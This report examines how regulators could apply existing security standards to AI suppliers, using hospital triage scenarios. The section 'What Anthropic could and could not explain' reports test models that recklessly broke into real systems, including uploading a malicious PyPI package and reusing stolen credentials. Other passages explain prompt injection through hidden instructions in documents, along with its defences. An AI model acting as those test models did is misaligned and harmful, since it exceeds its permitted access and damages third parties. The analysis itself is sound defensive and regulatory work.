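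A regulator can fairly apply an existing standard to AI if the failing has a known remedy, compliance leaves evidence, the supplier controls the fix, and someone can trace the harm.

Fining a supplier when no remedy is known punishes it for bad luck. Multi-factor authentication was a familiar product when Advanced left it off Staffplan, so the ICO could reasonably expect the company to use it. Article 32 refers to the state of the art, so a regulator has little basis for a fine if nobody has yet found a way to prevent the failing.

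Evidence of compliance might be a scanning report, a deletion log or a list of who can log in to which systems. An inspector can use it to check a supplier before anything goes wrong, and a regulator investigating a breach doesn't have to infer the failing from the damage.

Control is harder to assign with AI than with ordinary software. Advanced's customers couldn't patch its servers, so patching them was plainly Advanced's job. With AI, the model provider trains the model, the software company decides what the model can read and do, and the hospital decides how far its staff rely on the answers.

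Tracing harm to its cause matters more for compensation than for fines, because a regulator can find a breach of Article 32 without showing that anyone suffered. But most investigations begin with some harm. If a patient was treated late and nobody can tell whether the model, the software or an overworked nurse caused the delay, the regulator won't know what to investigate first.

The table applies these tests to the main standards from the supplier cases, and then to three problems that are particular to AI.

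| Standard | Known remedy | Evidence of compliance | Supplier controls the fix | Traceable harm | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Yes | Login settings and records | Yes | Usually | Good |
| Patching | Yes, for ordinary software | Patch records | Yes | Usually | Good |
| Response to alerts | Yes | Response times | Yes | Usually | Good |
| Checks on components and sub-processors | Yes | Version lists and assessments | Mostly | Usually | Good |
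| Deletion | Yes, for stored files | Deletion logs | Yes | Usually | Good |
| No training on customers' data without permission | Yes | Records of training data | Yes | Sometimes | Good |
| Incident notice | Yes | Dated messages | Yes | Usually | Good |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Partly | Permissions, logs and attack tests | Shared with the software company | Often | Partial |
| Stable behaviour after an update | Partly | Version records and repeated tests | Shared with the software company | Only with a before-and-after comparison | Partial |
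| Avoidance of model error | Partly | Accuracy tests | Shared with the software company and customer | Rarely in a single case | Poor |

### Ordinary security at a model provider

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 involved a kind of weakness regulators already know how to judge. In April the company investigated a report that outsiders had used Mythos, a model it had offered only to a small group of companies. The reported access was through an outside vendor's environment, and Anthropic had found no breach of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

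SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the outsiders belonged to an online forum and got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. If so, a second login check might not have helped, since a willing member could have passed it for the others. Limiting the contractor's account to what it needed and monitoring it for unusual use would probably have helped more.

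In October the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited ordinary business software from other companies and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic had authorised outside researchers to test its systems, but it accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all its testing and says the start-up overstated the national security implications.

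The agents also reached some business contact details and basic account records of customers and partners, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They did not reach customers' messages to the models, the models' answers or the weights. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report and thought that connecting outside software to company systems was a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

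A regulator wouldn't need a new standard to investigate an intrusion like this. It could ask for Anthropic's assessment of each vendor, the permissions each tool had, and the time between the first alert and the end of the intrusion. Anthropic may have a good answer on the last point. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. By comparison, Capita took 58 hours to respond effectively to a serious alert.

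A deletion requirement fits model providers well as long as the data stay in files, because a provider can delete a transcript like any other document. If it has trained a model on the transcript, it can't easily remove what the model learned, and may have to retrain the model without it. A ban on training therefore protects patients better than a promise to delete. The CNIL's reasoning about Mobius, which improved its own product with a customer's data, applies almost unchanged to a provider that trains a model on such data. The provider's training records would show whether it had kept to the ban, but a customer would have trouble detecting a violation from outside.

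Patching applies to the servers and programs around a model, but not in the same way to the model itself. An ordinary software company can correct the faulty code and publish a fix. A developer that finds a fault in a model's behaviour often has to train the model further, and can't be sure that the training has removed the fault or left everything else working as before.

### What Anthropic could and could not explain

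In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

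A penalty based on the open connection would pass all four tests. Engineers know how to cut a test environment off from the internet, and the network settings are evidence of whether this was done. Anthropic and its partner controlled those settings, and the attacks went out through the open connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

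The models' behaviour is much harder to turn into a standard. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single root cause in the training. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is a real improvement, but hardly a remedy that a regulator could require of other vendors.

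Anthropic had kept enough records to reconstruct what the models did, step by step. It could therefore trace the harm to particular actions by a particular model, but couldn't fully explain why the model took them. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents, and it later widened the search to about 481 million. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating independently.

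These incidents are weak evidence of how a hospital's model would behave, because the models were instructed to attack and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The organisations they attacked were not involved as Anthropic's customers, so a processor's duties would not be the natural basis for a case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed a case of its own models breaking out of an isolated test environment.

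### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is working on as a single sequence of text. Anyone who can add text to the document can therefore try to give the model instructions, for example in white text on a white page. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, the technique that let an attacker into Miljödata's server. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by making the database treat a visitor's input only as data. David C of the NCSC argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this may never be possible for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in division between data and instructions. Filtering out suspicious phrases doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker can keep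 rewording the instruction. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder but not impossible.

David C recommends assuming that a model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limiting the damage it can do. While a model reads an email from a stranger, it should have no more access than the stranger would. Ordinary code should enforce this limit, because an attacker can't override it with a prompt. The supplier should also log what the model reads, writes and tries to do, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

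This advice turns part of an unsolved problem into the familiar one of limiting access to data. It would be unfair to fine a supplier merely because its model followed a hidden instruction. But a regulator could ask why the model had access to every patient's record while it was reading one letter, and an inspector could have asked that before the attack.

The limits are less practical for a product that needs wide access to be useful, such as an assistant that searches all of a hospital's records for staff. David C accepts that some systems can't tolerate the remaining risk and may be a poor use of language models. A regulator could reasonably expect a supplier to have considered that before selling such a product to a hospital.

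### Yardsticks for AI security

The most useful standard so far for a hospital's suppliers is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. It builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI security and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

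The standard divides duties between developers, which create or adapt models, and system operators, which build them into products or run them. In the hospital's case, these are mainly the model provider and the software company. Several provisions are specific enough for an investigator to check:

- An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job.
- A company that uses an outside provider must assess it first.
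- A developer must tell operators about security threats that it can't resolve.
- An operator must log what the system and its users do.

The ETSI standard is vaguer about ordinary security than the documents the ICO used against Advanced. It requires "appropriate measures" to control access, but doesn't mention multi-factor authentication or set a deadline for patches. A regulator would still do better to use Cyber Essentials for multi-factor authentication and patching.

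One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed to withstand attacks on AI, although the same document accepts that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls they use. If a regulator read the requirement literally, every successful prompt injection would prove a violation. The CJEU rejected similar reasoning about Article 32 in the Bulgarian case. A fairer reading is that suppliers must design for such attacks and show how they did it.

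The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has more official standing because the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories of the whole code include Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is of limited use to a hospital because, like the AI Act's own security duty, it mainly protects the model. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires protection against a model being stolen, or released or accessed without authorisation. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, not to the systems that other companies build with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape expectations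 worldwide as a minimum standard, but those expectations would mostly concern protecting the public from dangerous models.

The code's transparency chapter is more useful to the software company. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider that has signed the code must normally supply further information within 14 days if the company explains why it needs the information to build a model into its product safely or to comply with its own duties.

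ISO 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can have an auditor certify that it has policies, assesses risks and reviews its AI systems. The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for approving updates. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a required level of resistance to prompt injection, so two certified companies could sell products of very different quality. Capita suffered a breach despite its accreditation under the security standard ISO 27001, which shows the risk of relying on such certificates alone.

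American guidance may eventually be more exact. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* shows that the work is unfinished. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In its January discussion draft, NIST (2026) covered only predictive AI and asked for comments even on the draft's structure.

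NIST has also drafted a more general profile on AI and cybersecurity, which extends checks on suppliers to the origin and integrity of their data, according to the National Law Review. A regulator couldn't fairly punish a supplier now for departing from either draft. But NIST's existing advice on passwords, patches and logging doesn't depend on these drafts, and a model provider has no better excuse for ignoring it than Illumina had.

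### Case A: the stolen password

Suppose an English hospital buys software that sorts referral letters by urgency. The software firm is a processor with a turnover of £30 million. It sends each letter to a model provider, a sub-processor whose group has a turnover of £20 billion. A nurse reviews the ranking.

An attacker uses an employee's stolen password to enter the model provider's storage, which has no second login check, and copies transcripts that contain the letters. The provider's duty comes from Article 32, which also applies to sub-processors, and the standards are the same NCSC advice and Cyber Essentials rules that the ICO applied to Advanced. The evidence would be login settings, access logs and the dates on the transcripts. If the provider should have deleted some transcripts months earlier, keeping them could be a separate violation.

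The ICO would probably be the regulator, and it would probably target the model provider. The software firm would remain liable to the hospital for the failure of the provider, its sub-processor. But the firm wouldn't deserve a fine if it had properly checked the provider and its contract, and neither would the hospital if it had properly checked the firm.

The maximum fine would be 2% of £20 billion, or £400 million. If the ICO rated the infringement at 40% of the maximum, as it did for Capita plc, the fine would be roughly £160 million. Under the ICO's *Step 3*, a group this large normally gets no reduction for size. If the ICO considered the provider a joint controller, the maximum would rise to 4% and the fine would double to roughly £320 million.

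If the same thing had happened at the software firm, the fixed maximum of £8.7 million would apply. Taking 40% of that gives £3.48 million. For a company of that size, the ICO suggests reducing this to between 2% and 10% of its value, so the starting point would be between £69,600 and £348,000.

The provider's starting point is about 460 times the top of the firm's range, for the same mistake with the same letters. As a share of turnover, the two are similar, at 0.8% for the provider and between 0.2% and 1.2% for the firm. The final fines could differ from these figures, because the ICO would still consider mitigation, proportionality and settlement. It might well hesitate over £160 million, which is eight times what British Airways paid.

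### Case B: the letter with hidden text

A referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to look up another patient and include that person's diagnosis in the reply. If the model follows the instruction, the software sends the diagnosis to whoever submitted the letter.

Article 32 applies again, and the ICO would be the likely regulator. The best yardsticks are the NCSC's advice to restrict the model's access and ETSI's rule on permissions. An investigator would look at what the model could read, whether the firm had tested it with hostile letters, and whether the logs recorded earlier failed attempts.

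The software firm would probably bear most of the blame, because it gave the model access to other patients' records and let it send replies unchecked. It could have had the model read each letter separately and return only an urgency score, with an ordinary program sorting the scores. A hidden instruction might still have wrongly moved one patient up the list, but it couldn't have revealed anyone else's diagnosis.

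The model provider would bear more responsibility if it had told the firm that its model was immune to such attacks, or had known of a particular weakness and not disclosed it. The hospital should have assessed the risk before it connected the product to its records. If it had insisted on full access against the firm's advice, it would deserve much of the blame.

### Case C: the unannounced update

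The model provider replaces the model with a newer version without telling anyone. The new version is better at most tasks but worse at triage. The old version wrongly marked 2% of urgent referrals as routine, and the new one wrongly marks 6%. Because no data has leaked, nobody receives a breach notice.

The hospital would have difficulty noticing the change. If it gets 50 urgent referrals a month, the average number missed rises from one to three. But the old model would have missed three or more in about one month in 13 by chance alone, so a single bad month is weak evidence that the model got worse. If the firm ran both versions on 1,000 old referrals that doctors had marked as urgent, it could expect the old version to miss about 20 and the new one about 60, a difference that is hard to dismiss as chance.

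Article 32 is a poor basis for a case because security didn't fail. The GDPR's accuracy principle binds controllers, so it would point the ICO towards the hospital. Medical device law fits better, because software that ranks patients for treatment would probably count as a medical device. The software firm would then be its manufacturer, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would be the likely regulator. The NHS clinical safety standard DCB0129 also requires makers of health software to identify hazards and reassess them when the product changes.

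The model provider could largely escape responsibility, much as the American power utility's contractor did, because the software firm sells the device. The ETSI standard has a similar gap. It requires operators to tell users before updating a model, but only recommends that developers help operators prepare for changes, for example with previews and numbered versions. The software firm therefore has to notify users of changes that the model provider may never have mentioned.

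Version records would settle much of the argument between the two companies. If the provider offered a fixed version and the firm chose one that updated automatically, the firm took the risk. If the provider changed a version it had promised to keep unchanged, it broke the contract, though the firm should still have tested the product regularly. In the United States, a state attorney general might act if either company had advertised a false accuracy rate, as Texas alleged of Pieces. The consumer finance law used against ACI Worldwide would not cover a triage tool.

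### Strict liability where no yardstick exists

Suppose the provider had announced the update and the firm had tested it properly, but the model still missed an urgent case for reasons nobody understands. Under strict liability, even a careful supplier would owe compensation for the harm its product caused.

The main argument for strict liability is that a patient can't prove carelessness if experts don't yet know what adequate care would be. The supplier chose to sell the product anyway, and it can spread the cost over its customers or insure against it. Strict liability also affects whether a company sells a product, not just how carefully it makes it. If a triage tool saved hospitals £1 million a year but its errors cost patients £2 million, a careful supplier that never had to pay for those errors could keep selling it at a profit.

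Strict liability could discourage the use of tools that are safer than the people they help. If a nurse misses 4% of urgent cases and a model misses 2%, patients are better off with the model. But if the supplier must pay for every error the model makes, while the hospital pays only for its nurses' careless errors, the model may look more expensive. A large provider could absorb that cost more easily than a firm with a turnover of £30 million. Hospitals might also check the model's answers less carefully if the supplier always paid.

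Strict liability would not solve the tracing problem either. In case C, the old version would also have missed one in three of the urgent patients the new version missed, and nobody could easily tell which ones.

The argument for strict liability in compensation claims is fairly strong, because a patient shouldn't bear the cost of an experiment that others profit from. The EU has moved partway towards it with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, so a supplier won't automatically pay for every wrong answer.

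Fines are different because they punish. The CJEU requires at least negligence for a fine under the GDPR, and that is the right rule for AI as well. If a supplier could be fined however careful it was, the threat of a fine would give it no reason to be careful.

### What a hospital should ask its supplier

A hospital usually has little influence over a large model provider, but before signing a contract it can require the software firm to find the answers. The hospital should ask for documents or a demonstration as well as assurances.

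- **Who receives our patients' data?** The answer should name the model provider and any cloud host, and state where each keeps transcripts and for how long. The hospital should ask for a deletion log, and for any exceptions that let a company keep data longer.
- **Can anyone reach those data with only a password?** If the firm or the provider offers a certificate as proof, the hospital should check that it covers the systems that hold the transcripts.
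- **Does any company train models or improve products with our data?** The contract should forbid this unless the hospital agrees to a specific use.
- **What can the model read and do while it handles a document from outside?** The firm should be able to show what happens when a test letter contains a hidden instruction to open another patient's record.
- **Which weaknesses can't you or the model provider fix?** "None" is a bad answer. A good one would describe prompt injection and explain how the product limits the damage.
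- **When will the model change?** The hospital should want a fixed version, advance notice, a repeat of the accuracy tests on its own past cases, and a way to return to the old version if the results are worse.
- **How quickly will we hear about a breach?** Each company in the chain adds its own delay. If the model provider has 48 hours to tell the firm and the firm has another 48 to tell the hospital, patients could wait four days before the hospital even knows. The firm should agree to pass on a warning the same day.
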